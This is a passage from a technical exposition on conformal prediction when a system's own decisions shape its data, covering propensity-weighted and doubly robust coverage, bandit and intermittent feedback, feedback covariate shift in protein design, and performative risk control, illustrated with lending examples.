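With 1,000 applicants and a margin of 0.964, about 450 calm cases and 50 volatile cases get variable-rate loans. The calm loans produce 16 misses and the volatile loans 34. An unweighted count gives 50 misses in 500 loans, which is exactly the 10 percent target. With weights, each calm miss counts as 1.11 and each volatile miss as 10, for a total of about 357 per 1,000 applicants, which matches the true miss rate of 36 percent. Because this rate is above the target, λ falls and the margin widens. At a margin of 2.4, only 10 volatile loans miss. They count as 100 misses per 1,000 applicants, and λ settles near 0.02.

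Weighting gives the right average because the propensity cancels. If the probability of a miss is m and the propensity is p, the weighted miss is 1/p with probability p × m and 0 otherwise, so its average is m. This holds in every round, even though the system sees only one action's outcome.

Adding up the updates shows that the average of Z approaches ε as long as λ doesn't drift too far. But Z is only an estimate of the real misses, so the guarantee now depends on chance. If K is the number of actions, π the smallest propensity and T the number of rounds, then with probability at least 1 − δ the worst error in counterfactual coverage is at most a constant times

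√(log(2K/δ) / (Tπ)) + log(2K/δ) / (Tπ)

The step size must be proportional to √(π/T). The environment may still react to earlier rounds, as long as it fixes the current outcomes before the system draws its action.

The product Tπ is roughly the number of times the system is sure to try its rarest action. With 20,000 rounds and a smallest propensity of 0.005, it is 100. Halving the error takes about four times as many rounds or four times as much exploration. Qiao and colleagues prove that no method that usually gives informative sets can improve on this rate in the worst case, except by a constant factor.

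*Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) evaluates a new policy by applying the same weights to a fixed batch of past data. It keeps the past cases in which the old system chose the action that the new policy would choose, and weights each by the inverse of its propensity. The resulting sets cover only the outcome of the action the new policy picks. Similar weights apply when a model selects its own test inputs.

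### A second estimate as insurance

Weighting has two weaknesses. The estimate is noisy when propensities are small, and it is wrong when the recorded propensities are wrong. The doubly robust variant adds a model that estimates the probability of a miss for every action. If this estimate is g and the recorded propensity is p, the method replaces Z by

g, if the system chose another action

g + (miss − g) / p, if the system chose this action

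where "miss" is 1 or 0. The method starts from the model's guess and uses the outcomes it sees to correct the guess. With g = 0, it reduces to the weighted version.

If the true miss probability is m and the true propensity is q, the average error of the doubly robust estimate is (g − m)(p − q)/p, which is zero if either the model's guess g or the recorded propensity p is right. Suppose the true miss probability for a volatile case is 0.68 and the true propensity is 0.1, but the lender recorded it as 0.2. The weighted estimate then averages 0.34, half of what it should be. If the model guesses 0.60, the doubly robust estimate averages 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.64, which is 0.04 too low.

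### Gaps in simulations and in real data

Qiao and colleagues measured counterfactual coverage directly in simulations, where they could generate the outcome of every action. When the system chose each action with a probability of at least 0.001, the nominal 90 percent prediction sets from adaptive conformal inference covered only about 42 percent of outcomes for the worst action.

Another simulation with five actions compared both the width and the coverage of the sets. The oracle is an ideal method that sees the outcomes of all actions, and the coverage gap is for the worst action.

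| Method | Coverage on the record | Width relative to oracle | Counterfactual coverage gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal inference | 90.0% | 71.9% | 0.233 |
| Propensity-weighted | 96.9% | 100.6% | 0.025 |
| Doubly robust | 97.0% | 101.6% | 0.021 |
| Weighted quantile of recent scores | 97.2% | 99.6% | 0.016 |
| Oracle | 97.3% | 100.0% | 0.0003 |

The only method that reaches 90 percent coverage on the record has by far the largest gap, as in the lending example. The best practical method in the table simply takes a weighted quantile of each action's 500 most recent scores and doesn't adjust λ.

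In the results for individual actions, how often the system chose an action was not a reliable guide to its calibration. Adaptive conformal inference had a gap of 0.186 for an action that the system chose in half of all rounds, mostly in contexts that favoured it. The gaps were below 0.01 for two other actions, which the system chose in only 5 percent of rounds each, but at random.

Both weighted methods can fail when the propensities are wrong. In a simulation with two actions, Qiao and colleagues found a gap of 0.017 for the propensity-weighted method and 0.252 for adaptive conformal inference. When they set the propensities as if both actions were always equally likely, the propensity-weighted gap rose to 0.252 too, but the doubly robust gap was only 0.030. The doubly robust method fails if the propensities and its model are both bad. In a harder test with ten contexts, wrong propensities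 and a model that treated all contexts alike, its gap was 0.306.

Gains on real data were small. Qiao and colleagues used click records from the fashion site ZOZOTOWN, with simulated rewards based on the observed click rates, and returns for four large US stocks. Adaptive conformal inference already had gaps of 0.023 to 0.025, and the doubly robust method reduced them to between 0.019 and 0.024. Weighting can also widen the gap. On the menswear records, incorrect propensities raised the propensity-weighted gap from 0.027 to 0.228. This suggests that the failure can be severe but gives little evidence about how often that happens in practice.

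In another simulation, the system used the prediction sets to choose actions, avoiding those with wide sets. When some outcomes were more variable than others, adaptive conformal inference had a gap of 0.290 and the doubly robust method had a gap of 0.030. When all outcomes were equally variable, adaptive conformal inference did slightly better, with a gap of 0.008 compared with 0.015.

### What the weights require

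The lender from the earlier sections, which approves everyone at or below a risk threshold, can't use these methods. Applicants above the threshold have no chance of approval, and weighting can't make up for outcomes that never occur. To use these methods, the lender would have to approve some of these applicants at random. If it would otherwise reject 600 of every 1,000 applicants, approving a random 1 percent of those 600 adds six loans. If 30 percent of the added loans default, that is about two more defaults per 1,000 applications.

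Choosing this exploration floor involves a trade-off. In a simulation with ten actions, raising the smallest propensity from 0.001 to 0.05 reduced the doubly robust gap from 0.226 to 0.020, but the average loss from choosing worse actions rose from 0.040 to 0.910 per round.

The lender must also record everything that influenced its choice. If loan officers sometimes override the system because an applicant seems unreliable, and don't record this, applicants with the same file and the same recorded propensity may have had very different chances of a loan.

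Delayed outcomes also hurt the doubly robust method. When outcomes arrived 1,000 rounds late, its gap rose from 0.058 to 0.137, while the weighted quantile's gap barely changed. Since loan outcomes arrive late, the simpler weighted quantile may suit lenders better.

Counterfactual coverage is about taking a different action in a single round, given the history that the system actually produced. Like replayed loss, it doesn't describe the applicants the lender would have had after years of offering everyone variable-rate loans. Qiao and colleagues state this limit.

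### When feedback arrives only sometimes

Many systems take only one kind of action, such as issuing a prediction set, but don't always learn the right answer. If feedback arrives at random with a known probability, the inverse weights work here too. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) applies them to a learner that imitates an expert and gets the expert's feedback only in some rounds. The method updates λ in those rounds alone and divides the step size by the probability of feedback, which preserves long-run coverage without assumptions about how the data arise. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) adds a way to use prior knowledge and proves low regret.

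Coverage is harder to guarantee when the feedback depends on what the system predicted. Guarantees for such problems differ in what is counted and which data they apply to.

| Problem | What the system learns | Data allowed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerting drivers to a ride request | Whether an alerted driver took the ride, and the cost | Any sequence | Success rate approaches its target |
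| Searching for a document | The right document, if it was in the list | Independent draws from one population | With high probability, every list meets the coverage target |
| Predicting against an adversary | The right label, if it was in the set | Adaptive adversary | Long-run miss rate at most ε, with high probability |
| Answering or abstaining | Whether an answer was right, if it gave one | Adaptive adversary | Wrong answers exceed a share ε of all answers by at most order √T |
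| Predicting or asking | The right label, if it asked and made no prediction | Oblivious adversary | Expected coverage at least the target, minus a term that shrinks to zero |

The ride-sharing example comes from *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues, 2026). A platform alerts some drivers to each request, and wants a fixed share of requests to succeed without bothering too many people. The ordinary update needs to know only whether each request succeeded, so the guarantee on the success rate holds for any sequence of requests. The platform alerts nobody if λ rises too far and everybody if it falls too far. Gollapudi and colleagues warn against the common practice of clipping λ to a fixed range, because the update then loses part of the record of past failures and the average success rate can stay off target. They also prove that the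 number of drivers alerted approaches the best achievable level, but only if requests are independent draws from one population.

In *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024) consider a search engine whose users can point out the right document only if it is in the list. If the engine ignores failed searches, it underestimates its miss rate and shortens its lists, which causes more failures. Their method starts by listing every document and shortens the lists only when a cautious upper estimate of the miss rate is low enough. It records each failure as a score at the current cutoff and never lengthens the lists.

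With a 10 percent target and 10,000 planned searches, the safety margin in the estimate stays above 10 percentage points for roughly the first 920 searches, so the user gets the entire collection on each of them.

*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* drops the assumption of independent data and treats each possible cutoff as an action in a bandit problem. In its loss function, a miss adds (1 − ε)(1 − 2ε) more loss than a hit, or 0.72 for a 10 percent target, and large sets incur a penalty that shrinks as the number of rounds grows. The set of all labels never misses, so a method with low regret can't miss often. The method also uses the fact that if one set misses, every smaller set would have missed too. On data about aircraft noise, the method missed less often than its target allowed but produced larger sets than a method that saw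 every label.

A language model that may say "I don't know" has a similar problem, because users can rate only the answers it gives. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, control the error rate among those answers, which corresponds to the default rate among approved loans rather than among all applications. They use each rating to evaluate several rules for when the model should answer. If the model answered with a confidence of 0.8, every rule that requires less confidence would have given the same answer, so the rating applies to all those rules.

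The guarantee is weaker if the model rarely answers. Suppose the guarantee allows 1,000 wrong answers beyond the target share over a million questions. If the model answers half of them, its error rate is at most 0.2 percentage points above the target. If it answers only 2,000, the excess could be as large as 50 points. The guarantee also doesn't cover how often the model would have been wrong on the questions it declined.

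A system can avoid selective feedback by requesting labels at random. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (2024) lets the probability of requesting a label depend on the case, but keeps it above a minimum and weights each label by the inverse of that probability. Its guarantee holds at all times simultaneously.

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies a stricter version in which the system must either predict or ask for the label, and never learns whether its predictions were right. It asks with the same probability in every round, so the labelled cases are a fair sample of the whole sequence. Each label also shows how every possible cutoff would have done. Over a million rounds with six possible cutoffs, the system asks in about 1 percent of rounds, and its expected coverage is at most 3.7 percentage points below the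 chosen level, even when each request for a label counts as a miss.

Skalse and colleagues tested this on a monitor that sorts prompts to a language model into one safe and 13 risky categories. They trained its classifier on ordinary prompts, and its accuracy fell from 79 to 59 percent on prompts rewritten to evade detection. The method used about 5 percent of the labels, yet at the same coverage its prediction sets were only slightly larger than those of adaptive conformal inference, which used every label.

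## Feedback covariate shift in model-guided design

Some systems choose which cases to examine as well as what to do with them. Suppose a protein engineer measures how brightly a few hundred variants of a fluorescent protein glow and trains a model on the results. An algorithm then uses the model to search for a brighter new variant. Making and testing a protein is expensive, so before ordering one the engineer wants an interval that contains its true brightness with 90 percent probability. The model's errors on past proteins are a poor guide to how wide this interval should be, because the algorithm favours proteins unlike most of those the lab has measured.

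### How measurements determine the next input

Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, describe this situation in three steps:

1. A lab draws n inputs independently from a distribution with density p(x) and measures a label for each. Here the inputs are protein sequences, and the labels are measurements of brightness or some other useful property, which protein engineers call fitness.
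2. These data, D, determine a new input distribution with density p̃(x; D), usually through a model trained on D.
3. The algorithm draws a new input from p̃(x; D). The relation between inputs and labels stays the same, so a given sequence has the same distribution of labels however the algorithm came to select it.

They call this feedback covariate shift ("covariate" is another word for input). The new distribution can depend on D in any way, as long as the order of the data doesn't matter.

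Ordinary and feedback covariate shift both change the inputs without changing their relation to the labels, but the new input distribution depends on the training data only in the feedback version. A lender faces ordinary covariate shift if it opens a branch in a town with older residents. It faces feedback covariate shift if it mails offers to the households its model rates best, because the model was trained on past loans, and different loans would have led to a different mailing list.

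The dependence matters because the same measurement errors affect both the model and the choice of inputs. If the lab happens to measure a dim protein as bright, the model overrates similar proteins and the algorithm becomes more likely to select them. The model therefore tends to overestimate the brightness of the proteins that the algorithm picks.

### A weighted quantile

The simplest solution is to keep some of the measured proteins out of the training data and use them only for calibration. Once the engineer has trained the model, the design distribution is fixed and doesn't depend on the held-out proteins. This turns the problem into ordinary covariate shift. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues handles that case by weighting each held-out error by the likelihood ratio p̃(x)/p(x). If the algorithm is four times as likely as the original sampling to produce a sequence, the error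 on that sequence gets a weight of 4.

Suppose the model's errors on four held-out proteins are 1, 2, 3 and 4, with weights 1, 1, 2 and 4, and the new protein has weight 2. The error on the new protein is still unknown, so the method conservatively treats it as infinite.

| Error | Weight | Share of total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 2 | 20% | 40% |
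| 4 | 4 | 40% | 80% |
| Infinite (new protein) | 2 | 20% | 100% |

The 80 percent bound is 4, the smallest error at which the running total reaches 80 percent. If the model predicts a fitness of 10 for the new protein, the 80 percent interval runs from 6 to 14. The 90 percent bound is infinite because the four known errors carry only 80 percent of the weight, and the new protein carries the other 20. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) notes that, in general, the bound is infinite exactly when the held-out points' combined share of the weight is less than the coverage target. An infinite interval means the lab has too little data about proteins like this one.

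### Trying out every possible label

Holding data back is costly for a lab with only a hundred measurements. Fannjiang and colleagues also give a method that uses every measurement for both training and calibration. Let

v(x; D) = p̃(x; D) / p(x)

be the likelihood ratio when the design algorithm has learned from D. To decide whether a possible label y belongs in the prediction set for a new input x, the engineer takes these steps:

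1. Add the pair (x, y) to the n measured points, as if the lab had already measured y.
2. For each of the n + 1 points, train a model on the other n and record its error on the remaining point as that point's score.
3. Give each point the weight v(xᵢ; Dᵢ), where xᵢ is its input and Dᵢ is the set of the other n points. Then divide every weight by the sum of the weights.
4. Find the weighted 90 percent quantile of the n + 1 scores, and keep y if its own score is no larger.

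The engineer repeats this for every y on a fine grid, and the labels that pass make up the prediction set.

The weights change with y because the pair (x, y) is part of Dᵢ for every old protein. A high y usually makes the model favour proteins that resemble the new one. The algorithm would then be more likely to choose similar old proteins, so their weights rise. A low y usually has the opposite effect. Under ordinary covariate shift, the ratio is the same function for every candidate label.

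To see why these weights are correct, suppose the engineer receives all n + 1 points in shuffled order, including the new protein with its true label. The probability that point i was the designed one is proportional to the density of drawing all n + 1 points in the original way, multiplied by v(xᵢ; Dᵢ). The original density is the same for every i, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalized, leaving the weight from step 3. The designed protein's score is therefore a random draw from the n + 1 scores with those weights, and it is at or below their weighted 90 percent quantile with probability at least 90 percent. When it is, the true label passes the test in step 4.

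The cancellation works only if old and new inputs get their labels the same way. The proof also requires that the original sampling could have produced any input the algorithm might choose, since otherwise p(x) could be zero.

With 96 measurements and a grid of 111 labels, the computation requires training 97 × 111 = 10,767 models. Ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large coefficients, requires only 97 because each of its predictions is a linear function of y.

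### Bolder designs and wider intervals

Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on two fluorescent proteins that differ at 13 positions. Other researchers had already measured all 2^13 = 8,192 combinations of the two, at a red and a blue wavelength, so the true fitness of any design was available. In each trial, they trained a ridge regression on 96, 192 or 384 random sequences and then drew one design with probability proportional to exp(κ × predicted fitness). When κ is 0, all sequences are equally likely. A larger κ shifts probability toward sequences with higher predicted fitness. When κ is 6, a sequence is about 20 times as likely as one whose predicted fitness is 0.5 lower.

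They ran 2,000 trials for each setting. On the blue data, random sequences mostly had a fitness below 0.5, but many designs reached about 1.5 when κ was 4 or more. Coverage stayed close to the 90 percent target and never exceeded 92.4 percent, so the intervals weren't much wider than they had to be. The intervals grew wider as κ increased and narrower with more data. When κ was 6 and the model had only 96 or 192 measurements, many intervals contained the entire range of fitness in the data set, so they were valid but gave the engineer no information.

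The red data show why the interval widths are useful. Predicted fitness kept rising with κ, so an engineer who looked only at predictions would have chosen the largest κ. But the intervals widened so quickly that, once κ exceeded 2, the probability that an interval lay entirely above the fitness of one of the natural parent proteins fell. On the blue data, this probability kept rising up to the largest κ.

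Fannjiang and colleagues also tried the weights for ordinary covariate shift, which have no guarantee when the same data are used to train and calibrate the model. The resulting intervals were often too wide. The two methods gave similar results when changing one data point had little effect on the design distribution, such as with more data or a smaller κ.

In another experiment, they designed shells for adeno-associated viruses, which carry genes into cells in gene therapy. They had about 8.5 million measured sequences, so they could train a neural network on most of them and use 10,000 of the others for calibration in each trial. Coverage was very close to 90 percent at every κ from 1 to 7. Almost no prediction sets were infinite up to κ = 4, but more than 17 percent were at κ = 7.

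Overall coverage can hide differences between designs. Suppose 20 percent of designs get infinite intervals and overall coverage is 90 percent. Infinite intervals always contain the true value, so the finite intervals contain it only 87.5 percent of the time.

### Permutation weights for many rounds

Most design projects have several rounds. The lab measures the new protein, adds it to the data and retrains the model, which then guides the next choice. Once the lab has chosen a second protein this way, the data no longer consist of n independent draws and one designed point. Their order also matters, because the second design depended on the first.

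Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, extended the shuffled-pile argument to this case. The weight of each point is again the probability that it came last, given the pile:

weight of point i = total density of the orderings that end with i / total density of all orderings

They proved that intervals with these permutation weights have the required coverage for any joint distribution of the data that has a density. If the data are exchangeable, each of the n + 1 points gets a weight of 1/(n + 1), as in ordinary conformal prediction. In model-guided design, the unknown relation between inputs and labels contributes the same factor to every ordering, so it cancels, and the weights depend only on the probabilities with which the algorithm chose its inputs.

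Suppose a project has three proteins. The lab picks the first uniformly at random, and the algorithm picks the second after seeing the first, and the third after seeing both. For each protein that could have come last, we consider both orders of the other two. For each order, we multiply the chance of choosing the second protein by the chance of choosing the third, and then we add the two products.

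| Last protein | Chance of choosing it third | Chance of the second choice, summed over both orders | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 11% |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 22% |
| C | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 67% |

A method that accounts for only one round of feedback uses only the probability that each protein is chosen third, so it gives weights of 14, 29 and 57 percent. If C is the new protein, its weight is too low, which can make the interval too narrow.

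The exact calculation soon becomes impossible. With 32 initial measurements and ten designed proteins, there are 42! orderings, or about 10^51. If the initial points are independent draws and the model doesn't depend on the order of its training data, many orderings have the same density and can be combined, but about 5 × 10^15 terms remain. Prinster and colleagues keep only the factors for the last few choices. Keeping three factors leaves 40 × 41 × 42 = 68,880 terms. The exact guarantee doesn't carry over to this approximation, so its coverage has to be tested.

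They tested it on the same fluorescent proteins, starting from 32 measurements. With ridge regression, intervals that accounted for the last two choices kept coverage above 90 percent in all five rounds. Unweighted intervals and intervals that accounted for only one choice fell below the target coverage in some rounds. With a neural network and ten rounds, keeping three or four factors maintained coverage and gave nearly identical results, though some intervals were infinite.

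Prinster and colleagues also tested active learning, in which a model requests labels for the inputs it is most uncertain about. They ran 70 rounds on four data sets, starting with 16 calibration points. With 16 equally weighted points and a 90 percent coverage target, the prediction interval becomes infinite once the new input's weight exceeds 1.78 times that of each calibration point. They solved this by limiting how strongly the algorithm could prefer any one input, which kept the new input's approximate share of the total weight below 10 percent. The limit eliminated infinite intervals without reducing coverage, and it loosened as data accumulated. The models sometimes learned more slowly at first, but on most data sets they ended up about as accurate as without the limit.

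Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, developed another way to approximate the weights, for systems that choose actions. They make a table with a row for each round and a column for each data point. Each entry is the probability that the rule in that round would have chosen that point's action. Because each point belongs to exactly one round, they alternately rescale the rows and columns until each row and each column sums to 1. The last row gives the approximate weights.

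The errors were small in their tests but can be larger in very small tables. Suppose the round-one rule was equally likely to choose A or B, and the round-two rule was four times as likely to choose B as A. The exact probability that B came last is 0.80, but the rescaled table gives 0.67. If one fixed rule collected all the past data, no approximation is needed, because the exact weights reduce to ratios of new to old propensities, rescaled to sum to 1.

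### A probability for the next design or an average over all of them

Weighted intervals and the long-run bound both allow a system to influence its own data, but their guarantees differ. With exact weights, the interval for each new design has at least a 90 percent chance of containing the true label, starting with the first design, before the lab has measured any designed protein. Adaptive conformal inference guarantees coverage only as a long-run average, and it can correct its intervals only after the outcomes are known.

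In their active learning test, Prinster and colleagues included adaptive conformal inference with a step size of 0.005, and its coverage fell below the 90 percent target. This didn't violate the long-run bound, which at that step size allows up to 181 misses beyond the 10 percent that the target permits. Over 70 rounds, even a method that missed every time would have only 63 excess misses and would still satisfy the bound.

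The stronger guarantee for each design requires the engineer to know the selection rule. Fannjiang and colleagues point out that this is often realistic in protein design. Labs generate many of their initial sequences by random mutation with known probabilities, and the engineer writes the design algorithm. If the algorithm's probabilities have no simple formula, the engineer can estimate them by running the algorithm many times. But the weights can be wrong if a chemist discards some designs as implausible without recording why.

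Small errors in the weights can change the bound greatly. In the example with four held-out proteins, the 80 percent bound was 4. If the new protein's true weight is 2.1 instead of 2, its share rises to 20.8 percent and the correct bound is infinite. Jonkers and Ziegel (2026), in *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts*, allow for such errors by putting a lower and an upper limit on each weight. Their method predicts a band of probability distributions wide enough for every combination of weights within the limits. If the limits contain all the true weights with 95 percent probability, the band contains a calibrated forecast with at least that probability. In their experiments, which included protein design, the bands widened under stronger shifts and narrowed with more data.

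The engineer also has to choose a design rule before looking at the intervals, because using the intervals to choose the rule invalidates the coverage guarantee, as Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues explain in *Conformal Policy Control* (2026).

Even with a known and fixed rule, the 90 percent guarantee holds only on average over possible data sets, as in ordinary calibration. Guo and colleagues aim for a stronger guarantee, that the rule in use has acceptable risk with high probability, but they prove it only in the limit as the number of rounds grows.

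The long-run bound holds even if the selection rule is unknown and the relation between inputs and labels changes. If the lab's instruments drift and the same protein gives a higher reading every month, adaptive conformal inference still achieves its target average coverage over enough rounds. But it could reach 90% coverage by covering the labels of 90 ordinary proteins and missing those of the ten most unusual designs.

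The lender that mails offers to promising households can use weighted intervals if it chooses the households at random with known probabilities and the offer doesn't affect whether they repay. If the offer's high interest rate makes default more likely, the weights are wrong even if the lender knows each household's exact probability of being chosen.

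## Performative prediction and risk control when deployment moves the population

Weighted intervals fail when a lender's own interest rates cause defaults. Performative prediction, the framework of Perdomo and colleagues, covers such cases, but it assumes that a given rule always produces the same population. This is a simpler kind of feedback than an adaptive adversary can produce.

### One population for every rule

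Let θ stand for the parameters of a model. The distribution map D assigns to each θ the distribution D(θ) of cases that results from deploying that model. For the lender, a case z is an applicant's file together with the outcome. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the cases that it brings about:

PR(θ) = expected value of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ)

The parameter θ appears twice, because changing the model changes both the loss on each case and the mix of cases. If the population needs time to adjust, D(θ) can describe it after it has settled, provided it settles to the same distribution from every starting point. The robot stuck in the mud doesn't fit this description, and neither does a lender whose borrowers still carry debts from an earlier policy.

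A model θ is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is an induced loss. It is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower expected loss on D(θ), the population that results from deploying θ. The stability test is a replay because it evaluates every model on that same population. Retraining a stable model on the data it produces gives the same model back.

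### When retraining settles down

Many companies respond to shifting data by retraining on the latest batch. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this converges if the population reacts weakly enough. They measure the reaction by a sensitivity s, meaning that changing the model's parameters by a distance d moves the distribution by at most s·d. (They write ε for the sensitivity, but here ε is the target loss.) The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

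Two more numbers describe the loss function. Its slope with respect to θ changes by at most β when the data or the parameters change by one unit, and the slope rises by at least γ for each unit that θ moves. Retraining converges if

s × β/γ < 1

Suppose two lenders' models differ by d, and each lender retrains on the data its own model produces. The first lender's new model minimizes its average loss, so the slope of that loss is zero there. The second lender's data differ by at most s·d, so the slope of its average loss at the same point is at most β·s·d in size. Since the slope rises by at least γ per unit change in the model, the second lender's new model is at most (sβ/γ)·d away from the first's. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most sβ/γ. When this factor is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining approaches it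 from any starting point.

In a lending example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, a model forecasts repayment for two equally large groups of borrowers. It gives members of group A a repayment probability of 0.5 + θ and members of group B a probability of 0.5 − θ. Borrowers with higher forecasts get lower interest rates, which make repayment easier, so group A actually repays with probability 0.6 + 0.25θ and group B with probability 0.4 − 0.25θ. If the lender starts at θ = 0, it sees 60 percent of group A repay and retrains to θ = 0.10. Then 62.5 percent repay, so it retrains to 0.125. The next value is 0.131, and the sequence converges to 0.133, where the forecast for group A matches its actual repayment rate of 63.3 percent.

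Without enough curvature in the loss, even a tiny reaction by the population can prevent convergence. Suppose the loss is yθ, where θ lies between −1 and 1, and deploying θ makes the outcome y equal to sθ for some positive s. Retraining gives −1 after any positive θ and 1 after any negative θ, so it keeps alternating between the two however small s is.

When a population reacts suddenly to a change in the model, there may be no stable model. In Gupta and Ramdas's weather example, it rains exactly when the forecast is 50 percent or less. No single forecast is stable there, and a forecaster who retrains on the latest day alternates between 0 and 100 percent forever. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) instead let the forecaster draw at random from all its past models. They proved that if the models come from a method with low external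 regret, this mixture is stable for any distribution map, up to the regret per round. In the weather example, a forecaster who retrains on all past days gives forecasts that approach 50 percent, and in the long run no fixed forecast would have had a lower squared error on the same days.

### Why a stable rule need not be the best one

The stable lender with two groups has a mean squared error of 0.2322. At θ = 0.20 the error would be 0.2300, the lowest possible. There the model forecasts that 70 percent of group A will repay, but only 65 percent do. The error is still lower because the cheaper loans push the group's repayment rate further from 50 percent, which makes each outcome easier to predict. Retraining would undo this gain, because a forecast of 65 percent has a lower error on the data from θ = 0.20.

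The gap is small here because the reaction is mild. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie within a distance proportional to s/γ of each other if the loss is strongly curved and doesn't change too fast with the data. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the gap can be large in general. It is large in the version of the two-state world where a bold action always saved 0.05. Always acting boldly is stable there because a cautious action would lose even more in the bad states that boldness causes. But always acting boldly has an average loss of 0.50, compared with 0.15 for always acting cautiously.

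People look for stable models mainly because retraining finds them without anyone having to know the distribution map. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, compares the problem to a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. To find the best commitment, the lender has to know how borrowers would respond to rules it has never used. Even with that knowledge, the minimum can be hard to find, because the performative risk may not be convex even when the loss is. Miller and colleagues identified conditions under which the performative risk is convex, which lets a lender search for its minimum directly.

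### Calibrating on yesterday's borrowers

A lender that aims to keep risk at or below ε wants the least conservative rule that does so, rather than the rule with the lowest risk. Applicants' reactions to the rule complicate this choice too.

Suppose all applicants look equally risky and the lender approves a share λ of them by lot. When few people in town have loans, 20 percent of borrowers default. Every additional tenth of applicants that the lender approves adds 4 points to this rate, because families with one loan start to depend on a relative's loan as well. The performative risk per application is

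R(λ) = λ(0.2 + 0.4λ)

and the target is 0.10. The lender makes a handful of trial loans, sees a default rate of 20 percent and calculates that it can approve half of all applicants, since 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. But once it does so, 40 percent of borrowers default and the risk is 0.20, twice the target. A larger trial would have given the same answer, because the trial measured the old population accurately.

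If the lender recalibrates on the new borrowers, it overcorrects. With a default rate of 40 percent, it can approve only a quarter of applicants. The default rate then falls to 30 percent, so the lender raises λ to 0.33, then lowers it to 0.30 and raises it to 0.31. The settings converge, but some exceed the target along the way.

On average, the online update moves λ by η(ε − R(λ)) per round, so λ tends to rise when the risk is below the target and fall when it is above. This pulls λ toward 0.309, where R(λ) = 0.10. With a step size of 0.01, λ keeps fluctuating around that value, typically by about 0.03 in either direction.

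If the lender starts at λ = 0.5 and ends at 0.309, the exact equation for the average loss shows that learning adds (0.5 − 0.309)/0.01, or about 19, defaults to the number the target allows, however long the run. The lender never has to estimate how borrowers react, but they do need to react quickly compared with how fast λ moves. If their debts take two years to build up, λ can climb far past 0.309 before the defaults occur.

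Outside events can also move the resting point. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) study populations that respond to the model but also drift for reasons unrelated to it, as the lender's town would if its factory closed. They redefine stability and optimality to follow the changing environment, and determine when repeated retraining keeps up with it.

### Several resting points, or none

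In the example, the risk rises steadily with λ, but reactions can also make it fall. Fybish and Susnjak describe hospital models that flag patients likely to be readmitted. A flag triggers extra care, which prevents some readmissions. Similarly, wider access to credit might keep local shops open and their staff employed, so fewer borrowers default.

Suppose the lender's risk goes up, then down, then up again, and follows straight lines between these points:

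| Share approved, λ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, R(λ) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The risk equals the target at λ = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. At 0.2 and 0.7 the risk increases with λ, so the update moves λ back after a small disturbance. At 0.4 the risk decreases with λ. If λ falls slightly below 0.4, the risk exceeds the target and the update lowers λ further, until it reaches 0.2. If λ rises slightly above 0.4, the risk is below the target and the update raises λ until it reaches 0.7.

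Two lenders using the same method in the same town can therefore settle at very different approval and default rates. One approves 20 percent of applicants, and half of its borrowers default, while the other approves 70 percent, and one borrower in seven defaults. Both have an average loss of 0.10 per application, and the first lender's records don't show that the other resting point exists.

There may also be no setting at which the updates come to rest. Suppose 20 percent of borrowers default as long as the lender approves no more than a quarter of applicants, but above that level payday lenders move into town and the default rate jumps to 50 percent. If λ is the share of applicants approved, the risk is at most 0.05 up to λ = 0.25 and at least 0.125 beyond it, so no setting meets the target of 0.10 exactly. A lender that recalibrates from scratch alternates between approving 50 percent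 and 20 percent of applicants, with risks of 0.25 and 0.04, and its average of 0.145 exceeds the target. The online update instead keeps λ near 0.25. If the payday lenders arrive and leave as soon as λ crosses that level, the update spends about two thirds of its rounds just above it and a third just below, and the average loss is 0.10. An engineer who stopped the updates would get a risk of about 0.05 or 0.125, depending on which side of 0.25 λ was on at the time.

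If the risk is below the target at every setting, λ rises until the lender approves everyone. If the risk is above the target at every setting, the lender has no safe setting to fall back on, and λ falls without limit.

### Starting safe and moving in small steps

The online update can exceed the target for a while before it settles. Li and colleagues wanted every rule that a company deploys to have an acceptable risk. Their method, Performative Risk Control, starts from a setting with no loss at all and becomes bolder in stages. With their parameter reversed so that larger means bolder, each stage works like this:

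1. Deploy the current setting λ and collect n cases from the population that it brings about.
2. For every bolder setting λ′, compute the average loss it would have had on those cases.
3. Add a margin c for sampling error and a margin τ(λ′ − λ) for the shift that the move will cause.
4. Move to the boldest λ′ for which the total is at most ε. Stop when the move is smaller than a fixed minimum.

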